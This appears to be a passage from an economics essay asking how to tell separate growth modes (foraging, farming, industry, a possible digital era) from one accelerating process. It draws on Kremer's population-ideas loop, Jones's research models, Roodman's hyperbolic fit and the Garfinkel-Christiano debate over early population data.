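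Growiec measures development at two levels. Each era has its own measure, such as population for farming and GDP for industry, and one overarching measure, aggregate human control, applies to all eras. This has an advantage over using world product alone, because scientific knowledge could grow quickly for a century before it raised output much, and a historian who looked only at output would miss that growth. The digital era is the current example. Growiec (2022), in *Accelerating Growth in the Future*, cites suggestive evidence that the data dimension grows about ten times faster than GDP and calls for a global system of data accounts to measure it properly.

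One objection to choosing a different quantity for each era is that almost any period would then count as a new mode, because it is nearly always possible to find a quantity growing faster than the last one chosen. Cars, telephones and web pages all multiplied much faster than the economy in their early years, because each started from almost nothing.

The upper level of Growiec's scheme is meant to prevent this, since a revolution should also show up in human control. This would work if someone could measure human control on both sides of each boundary, but no statistical office collects figures for it, and it has no agreed unit. Until it has one, it is sensible to choose a quantity before looking for breaks and to use the same quantity on both sides of the boundary. Farming and industry pass this test with world product, and also with population alone, at least up to the 1960s, but the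 step from brains to foragers fails it. Fast growth in data does not yet make the digital era a growth mode, although it could be an early sign of one, as the growth in scientific journals may have been for industry.

### Real GDP is an index

Even world product is not quite the same quantity throughout. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said that "real GDP is not a quantity". Real GDP is gross domestic product after an adjustment for inflation. Statisticians can't add cars to haircuts, so they work out how fast the output of each good grew, weight each rate by the good's share of spending, and add them up:

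g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

They then link the yearly growth rates into a chain. Because the shares change from year to year, total growth depends on the order in which the changes happened.

Suppose an economy makes only wine and books, and the output of each rises tenfold, one after the other. Wine lovers spend 80 per cent of their money on wine and 20 per cent on books, and readers do the reverse. If the wine lovers hold all the money while wine output rises, and the readers hold it while book output rises, 80 per cent of spending always goes to the good whose output is growing. Real GDP then rises by a factor of 10^0.8 × 10^0.8, or about 40. If instead the readers hold the money while wine output rises, and the wine lovers hold it while book output rises, the growing good always gets 20 per cent of spending, and real GDP rises by a factor of only about 2.5. Both histories can start and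 end with the same goods, the same tastes and the same distribution of money.

Trammell says that real GDP growth between two fixed endpoints could in principle be any number, unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good whether rich or poor. Anson Ho, the Epoch researcher who interviewed him, would still call real GDP a quantity, because in physics the work done on an object also depends on the path it takes. Their dispute is about the word "quantity", since both accept that measured growth depends on the path the economy takes between the endpoints.

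New goods make comparisons across eras even harder. Trammell imagines an economy in which people consume only horses. A standard index doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses it would exceed the figure for any modern economy. Yet no number of horses would let someone in that economy live as well as a middle-class American. Hanson's series uses De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods, which is a crude attempt to deal with this problem. De Long chose the factor "somewhat arbitrarily", after estimating that three-quarters of world spending now goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. World product rose 59-fold from 1800 to 2000 without the allowance and 234-fold with it. Jones makes a similar point about the United States in *Growth Over the Very Long Run*. Income per person there rose perhaps tenfold in 125 years, but if official figures understate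 growth by one percentage point a year, the true rise was more than thirtyfold.

This weakens the claim that world product measures the same thing before and after the industrial transition. Trammell observes that growth in the Malthusian past mostly produced more copies of the human body, while modern growth mostly produces new and better kinds of goods. The exact size of the industrial step therefore means little. We can be much more confident that there was a step, because population growth also sped up about 20-fold, and counting people requires no price weights.

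A future mode might have no such backup. Trammell describes a typical life cycle for a good. When it is new and expensive, it accounts for little spending. As it gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises, and once they have plenty, its share falls. Goods in the middle of this cycle dominate GDP. If machines made the older goods almost free while the newest ones remained slow to produce, the fastest-growing goods would have hardly any weight in GDP. Measured growth could then stay modest, or even fall, after full automation.

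Trammell offers this as a possibility and doesn't expect it to hold growth down indefinitely. He thinks it more likely than not that measured growth will rise about tenfold within five decades. But because it could happen, a flat GDP series alone can't rule out a new mode. The economist William Nordhaus has suggested watching several variables together, including the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which should rise as machines replace workers. Trammell compares this to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window, since the share may rise only once the change is well under way.

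He proposes an earlier indicator for individual goods: the share of each dollar spent on a good that ends up with owners of capital rather than workers, counting every supplier. If this share reached one, production could continue with no human labour anywhere in the supply chain. He finds that it has long been about one half for semiconductors. A share of one would show that machines could make more of that good without more workers, though not that the economy had sped up.

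### Energy use and social development

Energy use avoids the problem of price weights, because a joule from firewood and a joule from coal are the same amount of energy. It also covers both farming and industry, from the food that people and draught animals eat to the fuel in power stations. But energy use measures what goes into the economy, not what people get out of it. An LED lamp gives as much light as a filament bulb for a fraction of the electricity, and several rich countries have increased their output for years without using more energy. A new mode based on better designs could raise output enormously while barely increasing energy use.

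The historian Ian Morris combines energy with other measures in an index of social development. Energy use per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology each score up to 250 points, with 250 set at the highest level reached in 2000. Morris puts energy use at about 4,000 kilocalories per person per day among Ice Age foragers, 31,000 in the Roman Empire and 230,000 in the West in 2000. Energy per person rose nearly eightfold between the Ice Age and Rome, while income per person hardly rose, so even the claim that farming did nothing per head depends on the measure.

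Different components can also give different lists of modes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) plots war-making capacity alongside GDP and finds the industrial revolution obvious in both, with changes on a scale "unique in human history". But farming barely registers in war-making capacity, because ancient armies score almost nothing on a scale that gives modern ones 250 points. Combining the components doesn't remove the problem, because how much each one matters depends on how they are scored. Energy supplies about 34 of the Roman Empire's 43 points, while information technology supplies less than a tenth of a point, even though the Romans had writing. If Morris had given equal points for each doubling instead of each equal increase, writing and printing would count for much more and the recent surge for much less.

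## A new feedback loop between output and inputs

Defining a new mode by feedback between output and inputs depends less on doubtful early figures than defining it by the growth curve. In the strict version, a new mode begins when output starts to raise an input it did not raise before. A looser version also counts the moment when an existing link first becomes strong enough to set the growth rate.

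On a farm, a good harvest can feed additional children and oxen, and within a few years they help bring in a larger harvest. But once people farm all the good land, a larger harvest can't add more of it. Workers and oxen, unlike land, are accumulable inputs, so a farming economy's growth depends heavily on how much its production relies on land.

### The loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer worked out what may be the oldest loop of this kind. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with an economy that makes its output Y from people and land:

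Y = A N^α T^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, N is population and T is the amount of land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a 1 per cent rise in the number of people raises output by about α per cent. Because the amount of land never changes, one can set T = 1, and income per person is then

y = Y/N = A / N^(1−α)

Better technology raises income, and a larger population on the same land lowers it.

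Kremer writes the Malthusian condition as y = ȳ, where ȳ is the income at which the population stops growing. Solving for N gives the population that a given technology can support:

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's exponent, 1 − α, is one third, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. In general, the growth rate of population equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α.

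The other half of the loop runs from people to ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everybody can use an invention once it exists, twice as many people improve the common technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = δN

where δ is the research productivity of one person. Putting the two halves together gives

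growth rate of N = δN / (1 − α)

The population growth rate is thus proportional to the size of the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When Kremer fits this relationship to estimates of world population, each additional billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to the annual growth rate.

| World population | Implied growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
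|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.002 per cent | 33,000 years |
| 170 million | 0.09 per cent | 780 years |
| 1 billion | 0.52 per cent | 130 years |
| 3 billion | 1.6 per cent | 44 years |

The doubling time falls 750-fold in this table, although the loop works the same way in every row. By the feedback criterion, even a fall this large doesn't prove that a new mode has begun. In this model, the invention of farming is only a large increase in A.

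Kremer argues that the loop applies to everyone who can share ideas, however slowly the ideas travel. This is consistent with some very populous countries having invented little in modern times, and with Belgium being far richer than Zaire, which has more people, because Belgians can use inventions from the whole world. Poverty might also make people less inventive, but with land's exponent at one third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. And in a Malthusian economy income stays roughly constant over the centuries, so this effect can't cancel the gain from a growing population.

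Kremer tests this directly using the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. A larger region could hold more people from the start, so it should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with 0.36, and then mainland Australia, with 0.026. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four regions that still had people falling in this order.

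The result supports the loop but doesn't prove it, since a large landmass also tends to contain more plants and animals worth domesticating. The quantities fit less well than the ranking. Kremer needs a loop about six times as strong as the one in the table to get the right density for the Old World. At the strength in the table, the Old World's population would have grown from 2.6 million in 10,000 BCE to only about 3 million by 1500, when it was actually around 407 million. This underestimate has little effect on the statistical fit because the early growth rates are all close to zero.

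### Why the loop broke

The loop continues only if extra output leads to extra people. To hold income per person constant, population has to grow at the rate δN/(1 − α), which rises without limit as N rises. Human populations can't grow by more than a few per cent a year, so technology eventually improves too fast for population growth to offset it, and income per person rises.

For a while, higher income still makes the population grow faster, because more children survive and more people can afford to marry. But above a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising a child. From then on, each improvement in technology raises income further, which slows population growth.

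If the population growth needed to hold income constant rises by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, it passes 2 per cent a year at about 3.8 billion people. World population was 3.7 billion in 1970, soon after its growth rate peaked. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Kremer estimated the 0.52 partly from population growth in those same decades.

After this, people still produced ideas, and ideas still raised output. But more output no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop was broken.

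### The growth rate after the break

Charles Jones has worked out how fast an economy of this kind grows. In his model, which goes back to Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, researchers add to the stock of ideas A at the rate

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

where R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people search at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if λ is below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already found the easy ones. Jones assumes that φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A gives

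growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at 1 − φ times the growth rate of A. The steady growth rate is therefore

g = λn / (1 − φ)

In the long run n has to be the growth rate of the population, since there can't be more researchers than people.

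Kremer gives a numerical example with λ = 1.2, which means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, and φ = 0.4. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.2 × 1 / 0.6 = 2 per cent. Income per person grows slightly slower, at about 1.7 per cent, because there is less land per person.

If the population stops growing, n is zero and the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero. Suppose φ = 0 and a fixed number of researchers improve technology by 2 per cent in the first year. They add the same amount every year, so after fifty years the stock of technology has doubled and that amount is only a 1 per cent improvement.

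This is a problem for the feedback criterion. If the model is right, growth became steady because the economy lost a feedback loop. Roodman points out that standard models produce steady growth only when the growth rate of one input is set outside the model. In Jones's model that input is population, which can play this role only because output no longer controls it.

The industrial era may also not have reached its steady rate. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) estimates from American data that 1 − φ is about 3 if λ is 1. A population growing by 1 per cent a year would then sustain technology growth of only a third of a per cent. Jones attributes only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people doing research.

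None of these can rise for ever. With the same figures, if they all stopped rising in an economy where technology had been improving by 2 per cent a year, the economy's growth would fall halfway to its long-run rate in about 15 years. The steady American growth of the last 150 years may therefore be a long transition kept going by one-off gains, and the loop that determines long-run growth may explain only a small part of that record.

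### A technology that waits until it pays

In *Malthus to Solow*, Hansen and Prescott (1998) explain the industrial revolution without any change in how people come up with ideas. Their model economy has two ways of making the same good. The farm technology, which they name after Malthus, uses capital, labour and land. The factory technology, which they name after the growth theorist Robert Solow, uses only capital and labour. Both improve at fixed rates that nothing else in the economy affects.

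A firm opens a factory only if it can cover its costs at the wage w and the rental price of capital r. This requires

B > (r/θ)^θ (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where B is the productivity of factories and θ is the exponent on capital. While everybody farms, population growth holds w and r constant, so the right-hand side doesn't move. B rises by about half in every 35-year generation and must eventually exceed it. In the simulation, factories have taken over more than 99 per cent of workers and capital three generations after the switch begins. Tastes, policy and the two production formulas stay the same throughout.

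Farmers had always put part of their output into tools and animals, so the switch from farms to factories pushed an existing loop from output to capital past a threshold. One per cent more capital raises output by 0.1 per cent on a farm and by 0.4 per cent in a factory. Land, the one input that nobody can accumulate, has an exponent of 0.3 in farm production and is not an input to factory production. The switch therefore meets the looser version of the feedback criterion but not the strict one.

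The stronger loop raises growth. Factory productivity improves by about 1.2 per cent a year, but income per person eventually grows by about 2 per cent a year because firms turn part of the extra output into more capital.

The account's weakness is that it assumes the 1.2 per cent growth in factory productivity. Factory technology improves steadily for generations before anyone builds a factory, and nothing people do in the model causes the improvement. Hansen and Prescott can therefore explain when fast growth starts, but they assume its rate. They do suggest that bad policies could keep factory productivity low, and that this might be why industry came to England before China. Their theory also doesn't explain why people eventually had fewer children, so they take the relationship between income and population growth from historical data.

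### Schooling and smaller families

Falling fertility is central to the other main account. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997), parents divide their time between working, having more children, and educating the ones they have. As long as farming methods stay the same, children can learn what they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, much of what the parents know goes out of date, and an education that helps people judge unfamiliar methods becomes more valuable. Below a certain rate of technical progress, parents do not educate their children.

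Technical progress, in turn, is faster when the population is larger or better educated. When the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, and the economy stays in a state that looks permanent. But the population grows slowly, much as it does in Kremer's model, and the rate of progress slowly rises with it.

At intermediate population sizes, the economy can settle into a state with no schooling or one with a good deal of it, depending on where it starts. Once the population is large enough, the state without schooling disappears. Parents then start to educate their children, the educated children speed up technical progress, and faster progress makes education even more valuable.

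Faster progress makes parents richer, so they can afford more children, but it also makes them want to spend more time educating each child, which leads them to have fewer. In the figures Galor and Weil cite for Western Europe, population growth absorbed two-thirds of the growth in output between 1500 and 1820. Between 1929 and 1990 it absorbed only a fifth, because the shift towards education had come to outweigh the effect of higher income.

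Schooling meets even the strict version of the feedback criterion. Education and progress start to raise each other only once the rate of progress passes a threshold, below which slightly faster progress has no effect on education. Parents' preferences stay the same throughout. The old loop between people and ideas pushes the economy over the threshold, so a new loop can begin without any outside event or special invention to mark its start.

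Schooling probably rose too late to have started industrial growth. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 had an average of 2.3 years of schooling, and those born around 1900 had 9.1. English births fell from 154 a year for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But British output had already grown by 1.1 per cent a year between 1700 and 1820, before either change. The education loop seems more likely to have kept growth going, and turned more of it into higher incomes, than to have started the acceleration.

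### New dimensions, hardware and software

A strict rule about new inputs needs a way to tell which inputs are new. Ships, ploughs and windmills are all capital, but someone who listed them as separate inputs could claim a new mode for each. Growiec's criterion in *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* is more demanding because it requires a new dimension of development as well as new key inputs and output, so an old feedback loop that only becomes stronger doesn't qualify.

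His later work gives this rule more content by dividing inputs in an unusual way. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that making anything requires a physical action and a set of instructions for it. They call whatever performs the action hardware, which covers human muscles as well as machines. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, whether a human brain or a computer program. Output is then

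Y = F(X, S)

where X is hardware and S is software. A weaver's arms and the loom both belong to X, and the weaver's knowledge of the pattern belongs to S.

In many tasks, machines can replace muscles and programs can replace thinking. But extra machines don't make up for missing knowledge. More looms, for example, are of little use if nobody knows what to weave. The elasticity of substitution between hardware (muscles and machines) and software (thinking and programs) is below one, so whichever is scarcer limits output.

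Growiec and colleagues use this division to separate two changes that people often treat as one. Mechanisation replaces human physical labour with machines and has happened on a large scale since about 1800. Automation replaces human cognitive work with digital software and, apart from some forerunners, dates from about 1980.

| | Performs the action (hardware) | Supplies the instructions (software) |
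|---|---|---|
| People | physical labour | cognitive work |
| Machines | physical capital: mechanisation | digital software: automation |

Mechanisation let people use output to replace muscle, but instructions still had to come from human brains until machines became programmable. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, treats the amount of digital software in use as proportional to the stock of programmable hardware, because copying a program onto another computer costs almost nothing. An economy that builds more computers therefore gets more instructions without needing more people. Output had not raised the supply of instructions in this way before, so automation passes the strict version of the criterion. But automation can remove the limit that human thought sets on output only if no essential task still needs a person.

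*Industry 4.0?* also uses this division to reject the idea of four industrial revolutions. It groups steam and electricity into one revolution because both increased people's ability to perform physical actions, and computers and artificial intelligence into another because both process information. Growiec and colleagues regard artificial intelligence as a second wave of the digital revolution, comparable to the arrival of electricity and the internal combustion engine in the industrial era. By this criterion, artificial intelligence continues the era that began with the computer, however much it speeds up growth.

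The table has only four cells, so people can't invent a new dimension whenever they like. But it has no obvious place for farming. Foragers already used muscles, brains and tools. Oxen might count as machines, but the early farmers of the Americas largely did without draught animals. Elsewhere, Growiec counts farming as a new era by using different dimensions, so hardware and software can't be the whole test.

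Automation also shows that a new dimension does not have to bring a new growth rate. Growiec and colleagues find that digital software made up a rising share of all software in American data from 1968 to 2019, but human capital still contributed most to growth, with digital software second. American income per person did not grow noticeably faster during this period than it had before.

### When an old loop gets stronger

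Most of the long-run change in growth may have come from a feedback loop between people and ideas that has existed since the Stone Age. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) simulates population and living standards from 25,000 BCE, using a version of this loop much like Kremer's. By the twentieth century, the simulated economy produces 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as at the start. The larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and inventors' use of existing ideas for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, which Jones associates with patents, prizes and more secure property.

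The 245 partly reflects what the rest of the model leaves unexplained, because Jones introduces the changes in that share to make the simulation match the population record. Still, without the twentieth-century part of the rise, the simulated industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later. Counting only new loops as new modes would therefore exclude the largest single cause of modern growth in this model, but counting every improvement to an old loop would make each reform of patent law a new mode.

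One way out is to separate changes in a loop's speed from changes in the pattern of growth it produces. If Jones's equation for ideas replaces the simple one in Kremer's loop, and everybody can contribute to research, population growth is proportional to N^k, where

k = λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

The population's growth rate rises with its size if k is positive and stays constant if k is zero. Better rewards for inventors roughly amount to a higher δ, which multiplies the growth rate by the same factor at every population size but doesn't affect k.

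With land's exponent at one third, λ = 1 and φ = 0, k is two-thirds, so each doubling of the population raises its growth rate by nearly 60 per cent. If 1 − φ is instead 3, as Jones estimates for the modern United States, k is exactly zero and population grows at one steady rate, like a single mode in Hanson's tables. So the same loop between people and ideas can produce either steady or accelerating growth, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Nobody knows whether Jones's modern estimate applies to ancient farmers.

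Kremer's population figures give a rough idea of how the strength of the loop has changed. If the growth rate is proportional to population, dividing the first by the second should always give the same number. Between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, the result is about 1 percentage point per billion people. It is between 7 and 10 over the next two thousand years, but has fallen to about half a point by the eighteenth century and stays roughly there through the industrial era.

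In early farming, an old loop thus seems to have run several times faster than before, so a rule that requires a new loop would not count it as a new mode. If k is zero, the growth rate measures the strength of the loop, and it also rises at least sevenfold after 5000 BCE. The timing depends on the accuracy of the population estimates, and population alone understates the change that came with industry.

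Separating speed from pattern only partly solves the criterion's problems. The clearest change of pattern in these models came when richer people began to have smaller families, but the growth of world product did not jump then. If a stronger loop can count as a new mode, someone must still decide how much stronger it has to be, and the obvious measure is the size of the jump in the growth rate.

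### Reopened loops and loops that lie dormant

Suppose people again had more children as they got richer. Output would then raise population, as it did for most of history, which would restore the loop between people and ideas. This would satisfy the strict version if "before" in its wording means just before the change, but not if it means at any time in the past.

The effect on growth would probably be modest. With the numbers in Kremer's example, an increase in population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year would eventually double the growth rate of technology, from 2 to 4 per cent. That would be remarkable by modern standards, but much smaller than the accelerations that came with farming and industry.

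Jones points out that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas. More output would then pay for more researchers, as in a Malthusian economy, but a factory can build a machine much faster than parents can raise a child. It makes more sense to classify a feedback loop by the inputs it passes through than by its general outline, because the inputs determine how fast it can run. Machine researchers would therefore create a new loop rather than revive an old one, as a baby boom would.

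Loops can also exist for a very long time without visibly changing the growth rate. At the strength in the first table, the loop between people and ideas added about 80 people a year to a world population of 4 million. No forager could have noticed this increase, or the even slower rise in the growth rate. In Galor and Weil's model, the potential link between progress and schooling is inactive for thousands of years.

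Whether a feedback loop is strong enough to matter depends on how fast the economy is already growing. An input's direct contribution to growth is its exponent times its own growth rate, so an input with an exponent of 0.01 that grows by 30 per cent a year adds about 0.3 percentage points to output growth. In a farming economy that grows by 0.08 per cent a year, this would make growth nearly five times as fast. In today's world economy, which grows by around 3 per cent a year, the same addition could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations.

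The same mode can therefore have start dates centuries apart under the strict and looser versions. The Jacquard loom of 1804 read its patterns from punched cards, so some of its instructions already came from outside the weaver's head. One could argue that the digital mode began there under the strict version, and a sharp observer could have said so at the time without growth data. Under the looser version, the mode begins only when programmable machines account for a large part of growth, which can't be dated without measuring growth.

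## Several modes or one accelerating process

All the criteria so far assume that economic history divides into separate modes. Kremer's loop between people and ideas casts doubt on this, because it can shorten the doubling time 750-fold without changing how it works. If one such loop explains the whole record, then foraging, farming and industry are names for the slow, middling and fast parts of a single curve rather than separate modes.

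### A growth rate that rises with size

The simplest equation for such a curve is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the economy, and s and B are constants. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the economy grows exponentially at the rate s. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and growth is hyperbolic. Starting from size y₀, the solution is

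y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The expression in the first bracket falls steadily and reaches zero at

t_c = 1 / (B·s·y₀^B)

when y becomes infinite. Since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate.

An economy can reach infinite size by a fixed date if each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant ratio. With B = 0.55, each doubling raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next one takes only about two-thirds as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6 years, and the total for infinitely many doublings is about 63 years.

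In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to 2,000 years of world population. They found a B of about 1 and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. With B = 1, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so the 3 billion people of 1960 should have become 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The actual figures were about 5.5 billion and 7 billion, so the curve was fairly accurate for three decades and then far too high.

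### Roodman's estimates

Roodman has made the most careful attempt to fit a single curve to world product. He wrote his paper in June 2020, with data up to 2019, and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026. Roughly speaking, his model is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where δ allows for a steady gain or loss, such as skills that people forget. The shocks matter because their effects build up. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel, the economy stays smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, which delays later inventions too. Earlier researchers mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated any gap between the curve and the data as a separate error, which ignores this.

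Using estimates of world product since 10,000 BCE, Roodman finds B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth would require a B of zero, which is eleven standard errors away. When he repeatedly simulates history from 10,000 BCE, actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he starts from 2019 instead, the median date at which the simulations reach infinity is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. Other choices of data give medians from 2041 to 2060. Making the oldest estimates almost three times larger or smaller moves the date by only a few years.

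But the 2047 date fits recent growth poorly. By the formula above, ignoring δ and the shocks, an economy with B = 0.55 must have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, 28 years before the infinity. World product grew by about 3.6 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019. With that rate, the formula gives an infinity in about 2069.

Roodman takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the model leaves out something that must eventually matter, such as natural resources. When he adds a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy grows explosively at first and then collapses to zero.

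The results of fitting a single curve also depend on which quantity is measured. For population, the median date at which the curve reaches infinity is 2175. For income per person, the model fails because income stayed flat for too long and then rose too suddenly. More than half the simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE reach infinity by 6600 BCE.

### How much of each step one curve explains

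A single curve can produce a large speed-up between two eras if the economy grows enough in between. The table below applies B = 0.55 to De Long's estimates of world product, without his allowance for new goods. It counts doublings from the middle of one era's growth to the middle of the next. The second row assumes that the foraging economy began only 200,000 years ago, with 10,000 people.

| Step | Doublings in between | Speed-up in the estimates | Speed-up on the curve |
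|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (from 1,000,000 BCE) to farming | 6 | 200-fold | 10-fold |
| Foraging (from 200,000 years ago) to farming | 8 | 25-fold | 20-fold |
| Farming to the twentieth century | 9 | 40-fold | 30-fold |

The curve explains most of the industrial speed-up without any change in how growth works. This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman estimated the curve's parameter B from much the same history. Whether the curve also explains the farming speed-up depends on when the foraging economy began. If we assume the long foraging era, growth sped up about 20 times more than the curve allows.

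Roodman runs into the same problem when he includes data back to one million BCE. An economy starting at that date has only about a 2 per cent chance of ever taking off, while in the version he slightly prefers, which starts in 10,000 BCE, takeoff is almost certain. He suggests that humanity may have been lucky, or that the model is missing something important. He prefers the later start partly because he suspects that, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, language changed how technology develops. So even the leading single-curve model probably needs one break, at some point before farming.

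### Later modes that start small

Roodman objects that Hanson's sum has farming and industry already growing two million years ago. This objection is much weaker if each term stands for a part of the economy that started small at its own date. Hanson points out that populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before farming became the larger part of the economy. The industrial term in his four-term fit shrinks as it is traced back in time, and in the fifteenth century it falls below the output of one person. Nothing in the data requires industry to have existed before then, and the formula doesn't apply to earlier dates.

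This does not explain why a new mode starts when it does. In a comment on an essay by Ben Garfinkel, Roodman objects that the sum predicts growth from the date, whereas a good theory would predict it from the state of the economy. Hanson's paper suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode may be proportional to the size of the economy, which would meet this objection. A larger economy would tend to find the next mode sooner, so the jumps would come closer together and, over a long enough period, look like a single accelerating curve. Both accounts could then be right, at different levels of detail.

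### Two centuries of steady growth

The single curve fits the best-measured part of the record badly. Roodman himself describes growth in income per person in the most advanced economies as nearly constant for 200 years, and Davidson finds no sign that it is speeding up.

Roodman's equation describes total output, so world product is a fairer test. Its growth sped up until about the mid-twentieth century and has since levelled off. Roodman finds that world product ranked increasingly high in the distribution his model predicts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and that each observation from 1960 onwards ranks lower than the one before. Independent random shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in one direction. He concedes in his comment that growth may speed up in episodes.

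Roodman also reasonably argues in his defence that steady growth is harder to explain. Jones's model relies on steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment.

The current slowdown is unusually long, though, when measured in doublings. World product has doubled about three times since 1960, which on Roodman's curve should have roughly tripled the growth rate, but growth has slowed instead. In the farming era, a pause of three doublings would have lasted nearly 3,000 years.

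### What the early figures can decide

If growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, that would favour one accelerating process over several modes. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found very little evidence of such a trend. Garfinkel traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

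Garfinkel fits the equation

growth rate of population = a·P^b

where P is population and b plays the same role as B. He starts in 10,000 BCE and adds one data point at a time. Until about 1750, he can't rule out b = 0, which would mean exponential growth. Giving more weight to longer intervals makes b clearly positive much earlier, but mostly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, b is again not clearly above zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

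Including the industrial era doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, because b would then be positive under either. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and grows by a steady 2 per cent afterwards. The regression gives a positive b even though the growth rate changed only once.

These results don't refute the single curve either. Garfinkel's range for b, using data up to 1700, runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes the value of 1 that Kremer's model implies, but Roodman points out that any value above zero still leads to infinity. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is only just outside the range.

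The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, shows in the comments that the evidence for acceleration within the farming era depends heavily on the estimated population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the 10,000 years before the year 1. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. Christiano thinks the estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and agrees that the data can't show whether growth sped up during the farming era.

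### Institutions, energy and the number of people

The early figures don't settle the matter, so much depends on which account seems more likely before considering them. Christiano prefers the single curve because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of exponentials. He suspects that people take separate modes seriously mainly because they have always heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

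Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, a fairly brief change from a slow-growing economy to a fast-growing one. He notes that most prominent economic historians do too. Farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants, through food, fodder and firewood, and land limited how much they could grow. Most people had no education, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. He attributes much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 to new crops, newly cleared land and better markets, and little to new machines.

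He also asks why industry began in Britain, when China had about 30 times as many people and comparable technology. A theory in which growth depends on population seems to predict that it would begin in China. Modern examples also suggest that institutions can matter more than population. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, mainly because of institutions.

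Roodman replies that economists' measure of technology already includes institutions and culture, and that a larger population can improve these too, because more societies try different arrangements and copy the ones that work. Christiano adds that a lead of a few centuries is well within the random variation in these models. This is a fair answer to the question about Britain, but it makes the theory hard to test. In about a quarter of Roodman's simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before the year 1, so a very wide range of histories would be consistent with the theory.

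Christiano's best argument is that a long list of differences between farming and industry doesn't by itself explain a sudden change. If energy, education, law and science all improved separately, their combined effect would probably be gradual. Anyone who believes in a jump needs to explain why they changed together. Garfinkel takes an explanation from the historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and count, which helped them develop the machines further. Garfinkel admits that causal chains of this kind are never entirely satisfying, but this one explains why several changes happened together.

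### A sudden takeoff without a special cause

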